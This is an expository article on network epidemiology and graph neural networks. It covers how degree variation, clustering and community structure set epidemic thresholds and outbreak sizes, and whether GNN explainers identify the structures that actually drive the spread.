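# Do explanations of graph neural networks identify the network structures that drive epidemics and cascades?

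## What is being compared, and why might the two sides disagree?

Network epidemiology is the study of how diseases spread through contacts between people. The same mathematics describes the spread of rumours, habits and technical failures. A chain of such events, each set off by earlier ones, is called a cascade. The theory relates the pattern of contacts to whether an outbreak takes off, how far it goes and who passes it on. More recently, researchers have trained graph neural networks (GNNs), neural networks that take a network as input, to predict who will catch an infection. A GNN gives no reason for its prediction, so attribution methods, or explainers, try to supply one by scoring each person or contact for its importance to the prediction. The people and contacts with high scores may not be the ones that epidemic theory identifies as driving the spread, though the scores are easily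 read that way.

### A network of five people

A network, or graph, consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. For example, in a network of five people called H, A, B, C and D, H might have an edge to each of the other four, while A and B also share an edge. A node's degree is the number of its edges, so H has degree 4, A and B have degree 2, and C and D have degree 1. A node with very many edges is called a hub. In this small graph, H is the hub.

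Clustering is the tendency of a node's neighbours to be neighbours of each other. Newman's *The structure and function of complex networks* uses a graph of this shape to show how to measure it. The clustering coefficient is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, where a triple is one node together with two of its neighbours. The graph has one triangle (H, A, B) and eight triples, six centred on H and one each on A and B, so its clustering coefficient is 3/8. Calculating the ratio for each node and then averaging gives 13/30, so it matters which definition a study uses.

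A graph has community structure when it divides into groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. Showing this takes a slightly larger graph, made by copying the five people and their edges and adding a single edge from C to C's double. Each group has 5 of its 10 possible edges, and only 1 of the 25 possible edges between the groups exists.

### How a disease crosses the network

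In the SIR model every node is susceptible, infected or recovered. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, places the model on a graph by allowing infection to pass only along edges. Suppose that contacts close enough to transmit the disease happen along an edge at an average rate r, and that an infected node stays infectious for a time τ. The probability that the disease crosses that edge is then

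T = 1 − e^(−rτ).

The transmissibility T is the probability that an infected node infects a given neighbor before it recovers. With a transmission rate of r = 0.1 per day and five days of infectiousness, T is about 0.39. Outbreaks can reach a large share of the nodes when T is above the epidemic threshold, which depends on how degrees vary across the network.

When T is the same for every edge and each crossing is independent, we can work out who gets infected by marking each edge with probability T. The outbreak reaches exactly those nodes that a path of marked edges connects to the starting point. With T = 0.4 in the five-person graph, an outbreak that starts at H infects about 1.8 other people on average, and one that starts at C infects about 1.0. Vaccinating H also protects others. If A then falls ill, the disease can reach only B, because every path from A to C and D ran through H.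 As Newman points out, vaccinating someone can destroy paths between other people. In epidemic theory, "structural cause" refers to facts of this kind.

### How a GNN makes its prediction

A GNN gives every node a list of numbers, called its representation, which initially holds the modeller's input, such as the node's present state. In one round of message passing, each node combines its neighbours' representations using an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or an average, then computes a new representation from the result and its own previous representation. *The Impact of Global Structural Information in Graph Neural Networks Applications* (2020) points out that after k rounds, a node's representation depends on all the nodes at most k steps away. Training adjusts the combining and updating functions. *Two-level domain-decomposition AdaGrad method for scalable training of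 graph neural networks* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which all nodes share the same functions and a last function turns each node's final representation into a prediction for that node.

Suppose A is infected, the other four are susceptible, and each node's representation is a single number, 1 for infected and 0 otherwise. If the GNN sums, then in the first round H and B each receive 1, while C and D receive 0. In the second round C and D receive H's updated number, which now reflects A's infection. If the GNN averages, H receives 1/4 and B receives 1/2 in the first round, even though each has one infected neighbour and runs the same immediate risk. To predict equal risk for both, an averaging GNN has to correct for that difference, which it can hardly do unless degree is also among its inputs.

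The resemblance to an epidemic is close. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Graph Neural Networks in Epidemic Modeling*, write the network SIR model as one set of equations per node, of which the equation for infection is

dIᵢ/dt = β Sᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Iⱼ − γ Iᵢ.

Sᵢ and Iᵢ are the probabilities that node i is susceptible or infected, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 if not, β is the rate of transmission along an edge, and γ is the recovery rate. The sum over neighbours looks like the combining step of message passing, and the rest looks like the update. *Finding Patient Zero* (2020) states as a formal proposition that a family of spreading processes, including these contagion models, is structurally equivalent to message passing. A GNN therefore has a suitable form for modelling contagion, but this doesn't guarantee that training will lead it to the right rule.

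The task here is to predict whether each node in a network is susceptible, infected or recovered at a given time. In *Estimating the State of Epidemics Spreading with Graph Neural Networks*, Tomy, Razzanelli and colleagues (2021) tested a demanding version of this task. They simulated epidemics on random networks of 500 people with an average of 30 contacts each. They gave a GNN the whole contact network but the health records of only 5% of the people, and had it predict everyone else's current state. The GNN classified 75% of the unmonitored people correctly. Its accuracy was 93% for susceptible people and 74% for those who had recovered or died, but only 52% for those carrying the infection, whom an isolation policy most needs to find.

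### Faithful to the model, correct about the process

An explanation of such a prediction is the last of four steps. A process runs on a network, a simulation records the states of the nodes, a GNN learns from these records, and an explainer scores nodes and edges by their importance to one of the GNN's predictions. *ExDiff* (2025) combines the simulator, the GNN and the explainer in one framework.

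Two standards apply to an explainer's scores. An explanation is *faithful to the model* if it shows what the trained model relied on, and *correct about the process* if it shows what caused the spread. Suppose the outbreak among the five people starts with A, passes to H, and then spreads from H to both C and D. D has tested positive, but nobody has tested H. The GNN relies on D's result to predict that C is infected too. This is reasonable because H is the only contact of both C and D. An explainer that gives D the top score is therefore faithful to the model, but it is incorrect about the process because D never infected C, and vaccinating D would not have protected C.

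The two standards also disagree in experiments. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a sparse linear model to predict the response and ranked the genes by Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to what each contributes as they are added one at a time. One version of the Shapley value credits only inputs that the model uses. Another accounts for correlations in the data, so an unused input can share the credit. In a separate mortality model, this second version gave weight to body mass index, which was not an input to the model. In the gene experiment, it recovered more of the 40 true causes than the first version did, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated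 group and drop the others, which may include the real cause.

So the less faithful scores were more correct, but this isn't a general rule. In the five-person outbreak, following correlations is what puts D at the top of the list. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. A loan applicant who wants a different decision from a bank's model needs to know what the model uses, while a biologist looking for genes needs to know about the biology. Someone deciding whom to vaccinate is like the biologist, and needs to know how the disease spreads.

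### Three places where the chain can break

**The data may not reveal the structure.** Prasse and Van Mieghem (2020), in *Predicting Dynamics on Networks Hardly Depends on the Topology*, tried to reconstruct networks from the changing states of their nodes, then used the reconstructions to predict the nodes' future states. One case was an epidemic on a network of recorded face-to-face contacts between visitors to an exhibition, in a model where people become susceptible again after infection. The predictions were accurate even though the reconstructed network was hardly better than one drawn by tossing a coin for every possible edge.

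This happens because node states move together. In a simulated epidemic on 1,000 nodes, 1,001 successive snapshots held at most 32 numerically independent patterns, far too few to determine the edges. In the five-person graph, if A and B always have the same probability of infection, no amount of such data can show which of them is infecting H. The result does not transfer directly to GNNs, because Prasse and Van Mieghem treated the network as unknown, while a GNN usually receives it as input. They also worked with smooth infection probabilities, whereas real records contain individual cases. Still, the result means that accurate predictions do not establish that a model has the right structure.

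**The model may not use the structure.** Tests of explainers often plant a known pattern in an artificial graph, such as a "house" (a square with a triangle on top), and treat it as the right answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house, so a GNN can predict correctly without the rest. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns more generally that a trained GNN may predict poorly and base its predictions on something entirely different from the planted pattern. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explainers, raises the same doubt.

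There is more direct evidence for contagion. Murphy, Laurence and Allard (2020), in *Deep learning of contagion dynamics on complex networks*, trained a GNN on simulated contagion and compared its output with the infection probabilities in the simulator. Their own design recovered those probabilities very well, but many standard ways of combining neighbours' messages did not. They suggest this is most likely because those methods were designed for other tasks. The figures from Tomy and colleagues make a similar problem possible in their GNN. Raising the monitored share from 5% to 20% gave each person about six monitored contacts instead of one or two, but accuracy rose only from 75% to 76%. The remaining errors may be pure chance, or the GNN may rely mostly on the overall stage of the epidemic and little on who is connected to whom.

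**An explanation may not reflect what the model used.** *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) measured the unfaithfulness of nine explanation methods, including random baselines, on nine real datasets and derived theoretical bounds on it. In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, leading methods failed when the true explanation was a large subgraph. This is a problem for explaining epidemics, where the cause may be a whole community or a long chain of transmission.

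This failure is also the hardest to check, because there is no independent record of why a graph neural network made a prediction. *Zorro* (2021) compares obtaining such a record to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about", which it calls impossible. Faithfulness alone is also easy to achieve, since, as *BAGEL* observes, returning the entire input counts as a faithful explanation.

### Why the question matters, and why epidemics suit it

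The public health uses of GNNs that Liu and colleagues survey include choosing whom to vaccinate, setting quarantine levels for individuals and restricting movement along particular routes. If an explainer picks D when it should have picked H, doses and quarantine orders go to the wrong people.

Simulated epidemics are unusually good for finding out how often that happens. The researcher wrote the rules, can log which edge carried each infection, and can rerun the outbreak with one node removed. None of this is possible with photographs or loan records. However, the log provides the correct answer only for the process. When an explainer's scores disagree with it, the fault may lie in the data, the model or the explainer, and each needs a separate check. Murphy and colleagues' comparison of learned and true infection probabilities checks the model.

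Few researchers seem to have examined this question. In their 2024 review, Liu and colleagues found that work on purely neural epidemic models had put no significant emphasis on interpretability, while explanations of models that combine a GNN with epidemic equations came mainly from the equations. Interest has since grown. *Graph-Based Epidemic Intelligence* (2026), a review of GNNs for epidemics, emphasizes explainability, with the aim of identifying the most critical individuals, contacts and territories. Outside GNNs, a systematic review, *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* (2025), still lists the "black box" problem among the significant challenges. Identifying individuals as critical also does not show that they are the right ones. *TrendGNN* (2025), which applies GNNs to epidemic and behavioural trends, leaves separating true drivers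 from correlations to future work.

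## How does the distribution of degrees set the epidemic threshold?

An outbreak grows when each infected node infects, on average, more than one other. On a network, this average depends on how many edges the infected nodes have, and they tend to have more edges than most nodes. A node with ten edges can catch the disease from any of its ten neighbours and then pass it to the other nine. Two networks with the same mean degree can therefore have very different epidemic thresholds.

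### Following an edge

Newman derives the threshold for networks that are random apart from their degrees. We can build such a network by giving each node as many loose edge ends as its degree, then joining the ends in random pairs. Let pₖ be the share of nodes with degree k, and E[k] the mean degree. If we follow a random edge to one of its ends, we reach a node of degree k with probability k pₖ / E[k] rather than pₖ, because a node of degree k holds k edge ends.

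Suppose the infection has just crossed this edge. The newly infected node has k − 1 other edges along which to pass it on, because the edge it was infected through leads back to a node that already has the disease. Averaging k − 1 over the nodes that edges lead to gives the mean number of onward edges:

Σₖ (k − 1) k pₖ / E[k] = (E[k²] − E[k]) / E[k].

Each onward edge transmits with probability T, so the outbreak can keep growing if T times this number is more than 1. The threshold is

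T_c = E[k] / (E[k²] − E[k]).

E[k²] is the square of the mean degree plus the variance. At a fixed mean degree, then, more variation in degree always means a lower threshold. Three networks of mean degree 4 show how much lower:

| Degrees | E[k²] | Mean onward edges | T_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes have degree 4 | 16 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Poisson (edges placed at random) | 20 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 90% have degree 2, 10% have degree 22 | 52 | 12 | 0.083 |

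In the last network, hubs are a tenth of the nodes but hold 55% of the edge ends, so an edge leads more often to a hub, with 21 onward edges, than to a node with only one onward edge.

If a disease has T = 0.2 and all nodes have degree 4, the first case infects 0.8 others on average and each later case infects 0.6, so the mean outbreak is 1 + 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 3 people. With Poisson degrees, the mean outbreak is 5 people. In the network with hubs, each later case infects 2.4 others on average, so the outbreak can become an epidemic.

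The derivation works only if the branches of an outbreak rarely reach the same node. Large random networks meet this condition, but triangles, which are common in real contact networks, violate it. The formula is accurate when the condition holds. Newman simulated outbreaks on networks of 100,000 nodes whose degrees followed a power law with a cutoff around degree 10. The formula gives a threshold of T_c = 0.329, and the simulations gave 0.32. A calculation that assumes everybody mixes with everybody gives 0.558.

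### Outbreaks as percolation

Bond percolation is the problem of marking each edge with probability T and finding which nodes the marked edges connect. The marked edges form only small clusters when T is below T_c, but above T_c one cluster, the giant component, contains a fixed share S of the nodes however large the network is. An outbreak that starts in the giant component becomes an epidemic and infects all of it, while an outbreak that starts elsewhere dies out. S is therefore both the share of nodes that an epidemic infects and the probability that a random first case starts one.

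To calculate S, let v be the probability that a node does not catch the disease through a given edge. Either the edge is unmarked, or it is marked but the neighbour at the other end has escaped infection through all its own other edges:

v = 1 − T + T Σₖ (k pₖ / E[k]) vᵏ⁻¹.

A node of degree k escapes infection with probability vᵏ, and averaging 1 − vᵏ over all nodes gives S. At T = 0.5, an epidemic infects 85% of the network in which every node has degree 4, 80% of the Poisson network, and 63% of the network with hubs. Hubs make an epidemic easier to start, but at this transmissibility the epidemic is smaller because most nodes in the network with hubs have only two edges through which they can be infected.

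The mapping is exact when every infected node is infectious for the same length of time and every edge has the same transmission rate. Kenah and Robins (2007) showed in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* that it fails when infectious periods vary, because a long infection raises the risk to all of a node's neighbours at once. As an extreme case, suppose everyone has two contacts, half of those who catch the disease are never infectious, and the other half stay infectious until they have infected both contacts. Then T is 1/2, and the first case infects nobody with probability 1/2. Under percolation, transmissions along the two edges are independent, so that probability would be 1/4.

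Kenah and Robins repaired the mapping by using directed edges, with an arrow from i to j if i would infect j. The threshold and the final size of an epidemic stay the same, but outbreak sizes follow a different distribution, and an outbreak is less likely to become an epidemic than ordinary percolation predicts. These differences arise because a node's risk of infection depends on its neighbours' infectious periods, which are independent of each other, whereas the number of neighbours it infects depends on its own infectious period.

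In many simulations, including those based on the network SIR equations, nodes recover at a constant rate γ, so infectious periods vary. The average transmissibility is then β/(β + γ). *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows that the threshold in terms of rates is β/γ = E[k] / (E[k²] − 2E[k]). For the three example networks, this threshold is 0.5, 0.33 and 0.091.

### Can the threshold disappear?

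In many networks, the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as a power law, k^(−α). If α is between 2 and 3, the network is called scale-free. E[k²] then grows without limit as the network grows, so T_c shrinks towards zero.

While trying to explain how computer viruses persist, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) discovered in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that such networks can lack an epidemic threshold. Virus strains survived for 6 to 14 months at very low levels, although antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks. With an ordinary threshold, every strain would need a spreading rate just above it, which is hard to believe. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani ran the SIS model, in which nodes become susceptible again as soon as they recover, on networks of up to 8.5 million nodes with α = 3 and found no threshold. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free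 networks with connectivity correlations* later extended the result to scale-free networks in which a node's degree is correlated with its neighbours' degrees.

Even without a threshold, very few nodes are infected when β/γ is small. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximation for the infected share, with a minimum degree of 3, is 2e^(−γ/3β). This is a quarter of one per cent at β/γ = 0.05 and about one node in nine million at 0.02, which would be a single infected node in their largest network.

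Real networks are also finite, so their degrees have a maximum, K. Take α = 2.5 and a minimum degree of 3. Treating degree as continuous, E[k²]/E[k] is √(3K), so T_c is about 0.06 when K is 100 and 0.006 when K is 10,000. The number of contacts a person has is limited too, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* mentions an estimate of 100 to 200 social ties per person. The survey also warns that degree variation still matters, since a model that gives everyone a similar degree can overestimate the threshold by a factor of ten or more.

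The threshold also depends on whether people can be reinfected. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, showed that the SIS threshold vanishes in large networks even when α is above 3 and E[k²] stays finite. This happens because the largest hub infects its neighbours, recovers, and catches the disease back from them. A hub with k_max neighbours can keep an infection going this way, without the rest of the network, once β/γ exceeds 1/√k_max, which is 0.1 for a hub with 100 neighbours.

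In the SIR model a hub can be infected only once, so it and its neighbours cannot keep reinfecting each other. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras simulated SIR outbreaks on networks of three sizes with α = 4.5. The results clearly favoured the degree formula, which gave a threshold of about 0.31 for all three sizes, over a formula based on the largest hub, which gave values between 0.06 and 0.11. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also consider the vanishing SIS threshold of limited interest to epidemiologists, because real contacts change too quickly for such repeated reinfection.

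Even in the SIS model, an infection that survives around a hub hasn't necessarily spread. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) reports simulations with α = 3.5 that showed two separate transitions. At the lower spreading rate, the infection covered the hub and its neighbours but went no further. It reached the whole population only at a higher rate. Physicists call the confined state localised, and it also causes problems for the matrix methods below.

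### Thresholds for a particular network

The degree formula describes an average over all random networks with the same degrees. Someone who has the actual contact network can do better by using its adjacency matrix A, the table of zeros and ones that records which nodes share an edge. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so the network SIR equation for infection reduces to

dIᵢ/dt = β Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Iⱼ − γ Iᵢ.

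The sum replaces each node's value with the total of its neighbours' values. Over many repetitions, this multiplies the values by an average factor of λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of A, per repetition. Infections therefore grow if βλ₁ exceeds γ, which puts the threshold at β/γ = 1/λ₁. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) credits this formula to Chakrabarti and colleagues, who defined the threshold as the ratio below which an epidemic dies out exponentially and above which it persists.

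In the SIS model, the infection provably dies out quickly below 1/λ₁, in an average time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Above 1/λ₁, it may survive around a hub without spreading through the rest of the network. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) claimed that λ₁ captures the whole effect of the network for every published epidemic model. The SIR simulations by Castellano and Pastor-Satorras contradict this, and *Epidemic processes in complex networks* says the 1/λ₁ result is not even qualitatively correct for SIR.

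The error comes from counting infections that go straight back to their source. In the simplified equation, if i infects j, then j adds to the infection of i, though in the SIR model i cannot catch the disease again. The non-backtracking matrix leaves out these return infections. It has a row and a column for each direction of each edge, and an entry is 1 only where one directed edge continues another without turning back. In the graph of H, A, B, C and D, λ₁ is about 2.34 but the leading non-backtracking eigenvalue is 1, because a walk that never turns back can continue forever only by circling the triangle.

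Karrer, Newman and Zdeborová (2014), in *Percolation on sparse networks*, proved that T_c is the inverse of this leading eigenvalue on large sparse networks with few short loops. When all nodes have degree 4 it gives 1/3, which is correct, while 1/λ₁ gives 1/4. On networks with many loops both are lower bounds, and the non-backtracking one is never the worse of the two. Karrer and colleagues compared them with actual percolation thresholds:

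| Network | 1/λ₁ | Non-backtracking | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, mean degree 5 | 0.161 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Random graph with four groups | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| Electronic circuit | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.465 |
| Gnutella file sharing | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Internet | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Amazon co-purchases | 0.043 | 0.056 | 0.097 |

The real networks are where both estimates fall short, in the Amazon case by more than 40%.

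Threshold estimates based on a leading eigenvalue can be far too low when the corresponding eigenvector is concentrated on a few nodes. *Localization and centrality in networks* (2014) found in tests that the leading eigenvector of the adjacency matrix was often concentrated on a hub and its neighbours, while the non-backtracking version was not. But the non-backtracking eigenvector can still be concentrated on a small dense core. In *Percolation and localisation*, Martin, Rogers and Zanetti (2025) studied a collaboration network of 4,158 physicists for which the non-backtracking estimate was 0.02 and the simulated threshold about 0.13. The eigenvalue reflected when a few tightly knit groups would become connected, which is a poor guide to the rest of the network. They propose using the largest eigenvalue whose eigenvector is spread over many nodes. For the physicists, this was the 14th or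 the 19th, depending on how one judges "spread", and gave an estimate of 0.10 or 0.12. They offer no general rule for judging this.

The choice of matrix depends on the disease as well as the network. For SIR on a sparse network, the non-backtracking matrix is the better starting point, provided its eigenvector isn't confined to a core. On dense networks the two estimates are close, and λ₁ is quicker to compute. For SIS on power-law networks, *Relevance of backtracking paths in epidemic spreading on networks* (2018) found that the adjacency matrix better captures how the threshold changes with network size, which is expected if reinfection between a hub and its neighbours sustains the disease. When temporary immunity hinders immediate reinfection, *Impacts of bridging nodes on the epidemic activation mechanisms* (2025) reports that a theory based on the non-backtracking matrix again works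 well for power-law networks.

None of these numbers measures how hard an epidemic is to stop. *Multi-scale Local Network Structure Critically Impacts Epidemic Spread and Interventions* (2023) compared real networks with randomly rewired versions of them. In the real networks, a higher λ₁ went with infections that were easier to control, the opposite of what was expected.

### How much degree explains, near the threshold and far above it

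Newman's result that a node of degree k is infected with probability 1 − vᵏ also shows when a node's degree helps predict whether it gets infected. The table applies the result to outbreaks that become epidemics on the network with hubs, where T_c is 0.083. The last row gives the share of the variance in who gets infected that degree accounts for.

| | T = 0.1 | T = 0.15 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.9 |
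|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, degree 2 | 4% | 13% | 21% | 58% | 97% |
| Infected, degree 22 | 35% | 79% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Infected, all nodes | 7% | 20% | 28% | 63% | 97% |
| Variance explained by degree | 14% | 25% | 23% | 7% | 0.3% |

Just above the threshold, a hub's risk of infection is almost proportional to its degree, so it is nearly eleven times that of a node with two edges. Degree explains the most variance in infection at roughly twice the threshold, because at T = 0.1 most hubs still escape infection. By T = 0.9 almost every node is infected, and degree explains almost none of the variance.

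At T = 0.9, a GNN that predicts "infected" for every node labels about 97% of nodes correctly without using any edges. An explainer that fails to highlight the hubs may therefore be describing that GNN accurately. So a fair test of explanations needs outbreaks with T at perhaps one to three times the threshold T_c, and reports of such a test should give both values.

It is easy to overshoot this range. At a mean degree of 30, as in the networks that Tomy and colleagues simulated, the degree formula gives a threshold of at most 1/29, about 0.034, for any distribution of degrees. If the degrees are Poisson, a transmissibility of 0.12 is enough to infect 97% of the population.

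Structure still affects when each node is infected. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes simulations on scale-free networks in which the infection reached the hubs first, then nodes of intermediate degree, and the least connected nodes last. A snapshot from early in a fast epidemic can therefore contain information about degree that is missing from the final tally.

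## What do clustering and community structure add once degree is fixed?

The degree formula for the epidemic threshold assumes that every onward edge leads to someone the outbreak has not yet reached. In real contact networks, two friends of an infected person often know each other, and most people's contacts are within a household, school or workplace. A disease can therefore spread differently in two networks with the same degrees.

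### Why triangles waste transmissions

In a large random network where every node has degree 4 and there are no short cycles, a newly infected node has three onward edges, so the threshold is T = 1/3. If each node's four edges instead belong to two separate triangles, the clustering coefficient is 1/3. When u infects v, one of v's three onward edges leads to w, the third corner of their triangle. But u may already have infected w, in which case a transmission from v to w causes no new infection.

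To find the new threshold, we can count infections triangle by triangle. When u brings the disease into a triangle, it infects v directly with probability T. If that fails, the disease can still reach v by way of w, with probability T². The same goes for w, so the expected number of new infections in the triangle is

2[T + T²(1 − T)].

Each newly infected node brings the disease into the one other triangle it belongs to. The outbreak can keep growing if the expected number is more than 1, which requires a T above about 0.40. Miller (2009), in *Percolation in clustered networks*, derived this expression as part of a general formula for networks that mix triangles with ordinary edges. His equations also give the share of nodes that an epidemic infects:

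| T | No triangles | Two triangles per node |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 54% | no epidemic |
| 0.45 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 96% | 94% |

Like degree, triangles make a large difference near the threshold and very little once the disease infects almost everyone.

Bigger cliques, groups in which everyone is connected to everyone else, make more links redundant. *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks* (Gleeson, Melnik and Hackett, 2009) compared three ways of adding clustering to networks in which all nodes have the same degree, and all three raised the threshold. At degree 6, the threshold is 0.20 without triangles, 0.21 if each node belongs to three triangles, and 0.24 if each belongs to two cliques of four.

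The non-backtracking matrix does not capture this effect. When every node has degree 4, it counts all three onward edges whether or not they close a triangle, so it gives a threshold of 1/3 either way.

### Does clustering raise or lower the threshold?

Some early work suggested the opposite. *Properties of highly clustered networks* argued that clustering lowers the threshold by providing many alternative paths between nodes, but also reduces the total number of people infected. Newman (2009), in *Random graphs with clustering*, found the same pattern in a model that gives each node Poisson-distributed numbers of single edges and triangles. The threshold fell as he raised the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.3 while keeping the mean degree at 2.

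However, Newman's comparison changes more than the number of triangles. Each triangle gives a node two edges at once, so adding triangles also makes degrees vary more, which lowers the epidemic threshold by itself. Triangles also connect nodes that belong to many triangles, and these nodes tend to have high degrees. This makes the network assortative, meaning that nodes of similar degree tend to be neighbours, which also makes it easier for an epidemic to start.

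Miller separated these effects by building comparison networks without triangles. He treated the ends of triangle edges and the ends of single edges as two different colours, then joined ends of the same colour in random pairs. This preserves every node's degree and the tendency of certain nodes to be neighbours, but removes the triangles. For a mean degree of 2 and a clustering coefficient of 0.2, his formulas give these thresholds:

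| Network | T_c |
|---|---|
| Poisson degrees, no triangles | 0.500 |
| Newman's network with triangles | 0.445 |
| Same degrees as Newman's network, no triangles | 0.400 |
| Same degrees and same mixing, no triangles | 0.382 |

The triangles themselves raise the threshold from 0.382 to 0.445. The threshold of Newman's network is still below 0.5 because its degrees have a variance of 3 instead of 2 and its well-connected nodes tend to be neighbours. Miller proved that, for all networks of this type, triangles raise the threshold and shrink epidemics when degree mixing is the same.

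He also gave an example in which the epidemic threshold is low because the best-connected nodes link mostly to each other. A third of the nodes have six single edges, a third have two single edges and one triangle, and the rest have only one triangle. The degree formula gives a threshold of 0.273 for this network, but the actual threshold is 0.241. The nodes with six single edges are in no triangles, and three quarters of their edges lead to each other. Removing the triangles while keeping how often nodes of each degree connect to each other lowers the threshold slightly further, to 0.240, so the triangles can hardly be what makes an epidemic easier.

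Controlling for the degrees of neighbours may not be enough to isolate the effect of clustering. In an example from Gleeson and colleagues, half the nodes have degree 2 and half have degree 3, and nearly all the triangles are among nodes of degree 2. This network has a threshold of 0.534. An unclustered network with the same degrees has a threshold of 0.625, and one that also matches the degrees of neighbours has a threshold of 0.555, so either comparison would suggest that triangles help the disease spread. Triangles appear to hinder the disease, by a tiny margin, only when the comparison network also preserves correlations between nodes further apart. Gleeson and colleagues say it isn't clear how to make such a comparison for a real network. The effect of triangles is well established in these models, but if someone rewires a real network and attributes the whole difference to clustering,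 that difference probably includes other effects too.

Studies also disagree about whether clustering can restore the threshold in scale-free networks, which can lack one. Serrano and Boguñá, in *Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks*, found that it cannot. They also showed that a random network can only have so much clustering before its degrees become correlated. In simulations with a million nodes and a power-law exponent of 2.5, strong clustering cut the largest connected part of the network from about 601,000 nodes to 125,000. That part included a small core of highly interconnected hubs, which stayed connected even when they removed nearly all the edges at random. Gleeson and Melnik (2008), in *Analytical results for bond percolation and k-core sizes on clustered networks*, used a different model, built from cliques, and found that very strong clustering can produce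 a non-zero threshold in assortative scale-free networks. As with Newman's result, the effect of clustering depends on how the model creates triangles.

### Two groups of equal density

Community structure can be studied in the same way, by changing where the edges go while keeping their number fixed. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and each person has on average a contacts inside their own group and b in the other, with Poisson distributions. If one generation of the outbreak has x new cases in the first group and y in the second, the next has on average T(ax + by) in the first and T(bx + ay) in the second. Adding these gives

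T(a + b)(x + y).

The total therefore grows if T is above 1/(a + b), where a + b is the mean degree. With a mean degree of 4, the threshold is 0.25 regardless of how the edges are split within and between groups, the same as for a Poisson network without groups. *Epidemic spreading in modular time-varying networks* reports a similar result for contacts that change over time. The threshold is about the same as without communities if the communities are very large or people differ little in how active they are.

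Grouping does affect when people get infected. Subtracting the two expressions shows that the difference between the two groups' new cases, as a share of all new cases, is multiplied by (a − b)/(a + b) in each generation. If everyone has on average three contacts inside their group and one outside, an outbreak that starts in the first group has 48% of its new cases in the second by the fifth generation. With 3.9 contacts inside and 0.1 outside, the second group's share is only 11% by the fifth generation and 20% by the tenth.

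In small populations, the disease may never cross between groups. Suppose two groups of 500 people have a mean degree of 4 and only five edges between them. At T = 0.5, an epidemic infects about 80% of the first group. Each of the five edges then has a 0.32 probability of starting an epidemic in the second group, because the person at its near end must be infected (0.8), the disease must cross (0.5), and the new case must set off an epidemic instead of a small outbreak (0.8). All five edges therefore fail to start one about 15% of the time. With a single edge, the second group would avoid an epidemic 68% of the time. Containment therefore requires very few edges between the groups.

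### When one group is denser

The threshold does change if one group has more contacts than the other. With averages of a₁ and a₂ contacts inside the two groups, and b across, it becomes

T_c = 1 / [(a₁ + a₂)/2 + √(((a₁ − a₂)/2)² + b²)].

Suppose people in the first group have 6 contacts on average and people in the second have 2, so that the overall mean is still 4. If contacts form regardless of group, each person has on average 1.5 contacts in the other group, and the threshold is 0.200. Reducing this average to 1 while keeping each group's mean degree the same lowers the threshold to 0.191, and reducing it to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.169.

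At T = 0.18, for example, an epidemic is possible in the divided population but not in the mixed one. Each case in the dense group infects 1.06 others there on average, so the disease can sustain itself. In the sparse group each case infects only 0.34 others, so the disease dies out unless the dense group keeps reintroducing it. Grouping therefore allows an epidemic but confines most of it to the dense group. This is the assortative effect again, since people with many contacts mostly meet each other. The matrix estimate for the physicists' collaboration network was too low for a similar reason.

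### Simulated outbreaks in divided populations

Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, tested the effect of communities in SIR simulations on networks of 2,000 people in 50 communities of 40. Each network started with 8,000 edges inside communities and 2,000 between them, for a mean degree of 10. They then strengthened the communities by moving one end of each of some between-community edges so that both ends were in the same community. This kept the number of edges fixed and hardly changed the variance of the degrees.

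Modularity, Q, measures the strength of the division. It is the share of edges inside communities minus the share expected if edges were placed without regard to community. Q was about 0.76 at the start. The disease lasted five days on average and had a transmissibility of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, about two to two and a half times the threshold from the degree formula. Structure should make a difference in that range.

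The size, duration and peak of the epidemics all depended strongly on Q. With Q at about 0.9, many outbreaks died out locally, while others spread through the communities almost one at a time, so an epidemic could last a long time with few new cases on any day. The averages probably understate how well communities contained the disease, because Salathé and Jones left out outbreaks that infected less than 2% of the population. That is 40 people, the size of one community, so the averages exclude nearly every outbreak that stayed inside a single community.

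The experiment also does not isolate community structure completely, because Salathé and Jones did not hold clustering fixed, and moving edges into a community of 40 tends to create triangles. The effect may therefore come partly from wasted transmissions within communities and partly from the shortage of routes between them.

Salathé and Jones also found that when communities were strong and doses were scarce, it was better to vaccinate people who lie on many of the shortest paths between others than people with the most contacts. The two groups overlap less as communities become stronger, because someone who connects two communities may have an ordinary number of contacts. A related measure based on random walks, which also takes longer paths into account, did best overall. This also held on contact networks they derived from Facebook friendships at five American universities. But vaccinating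 people who connect communities does little good if the disease rarely leaves the community where it starts.
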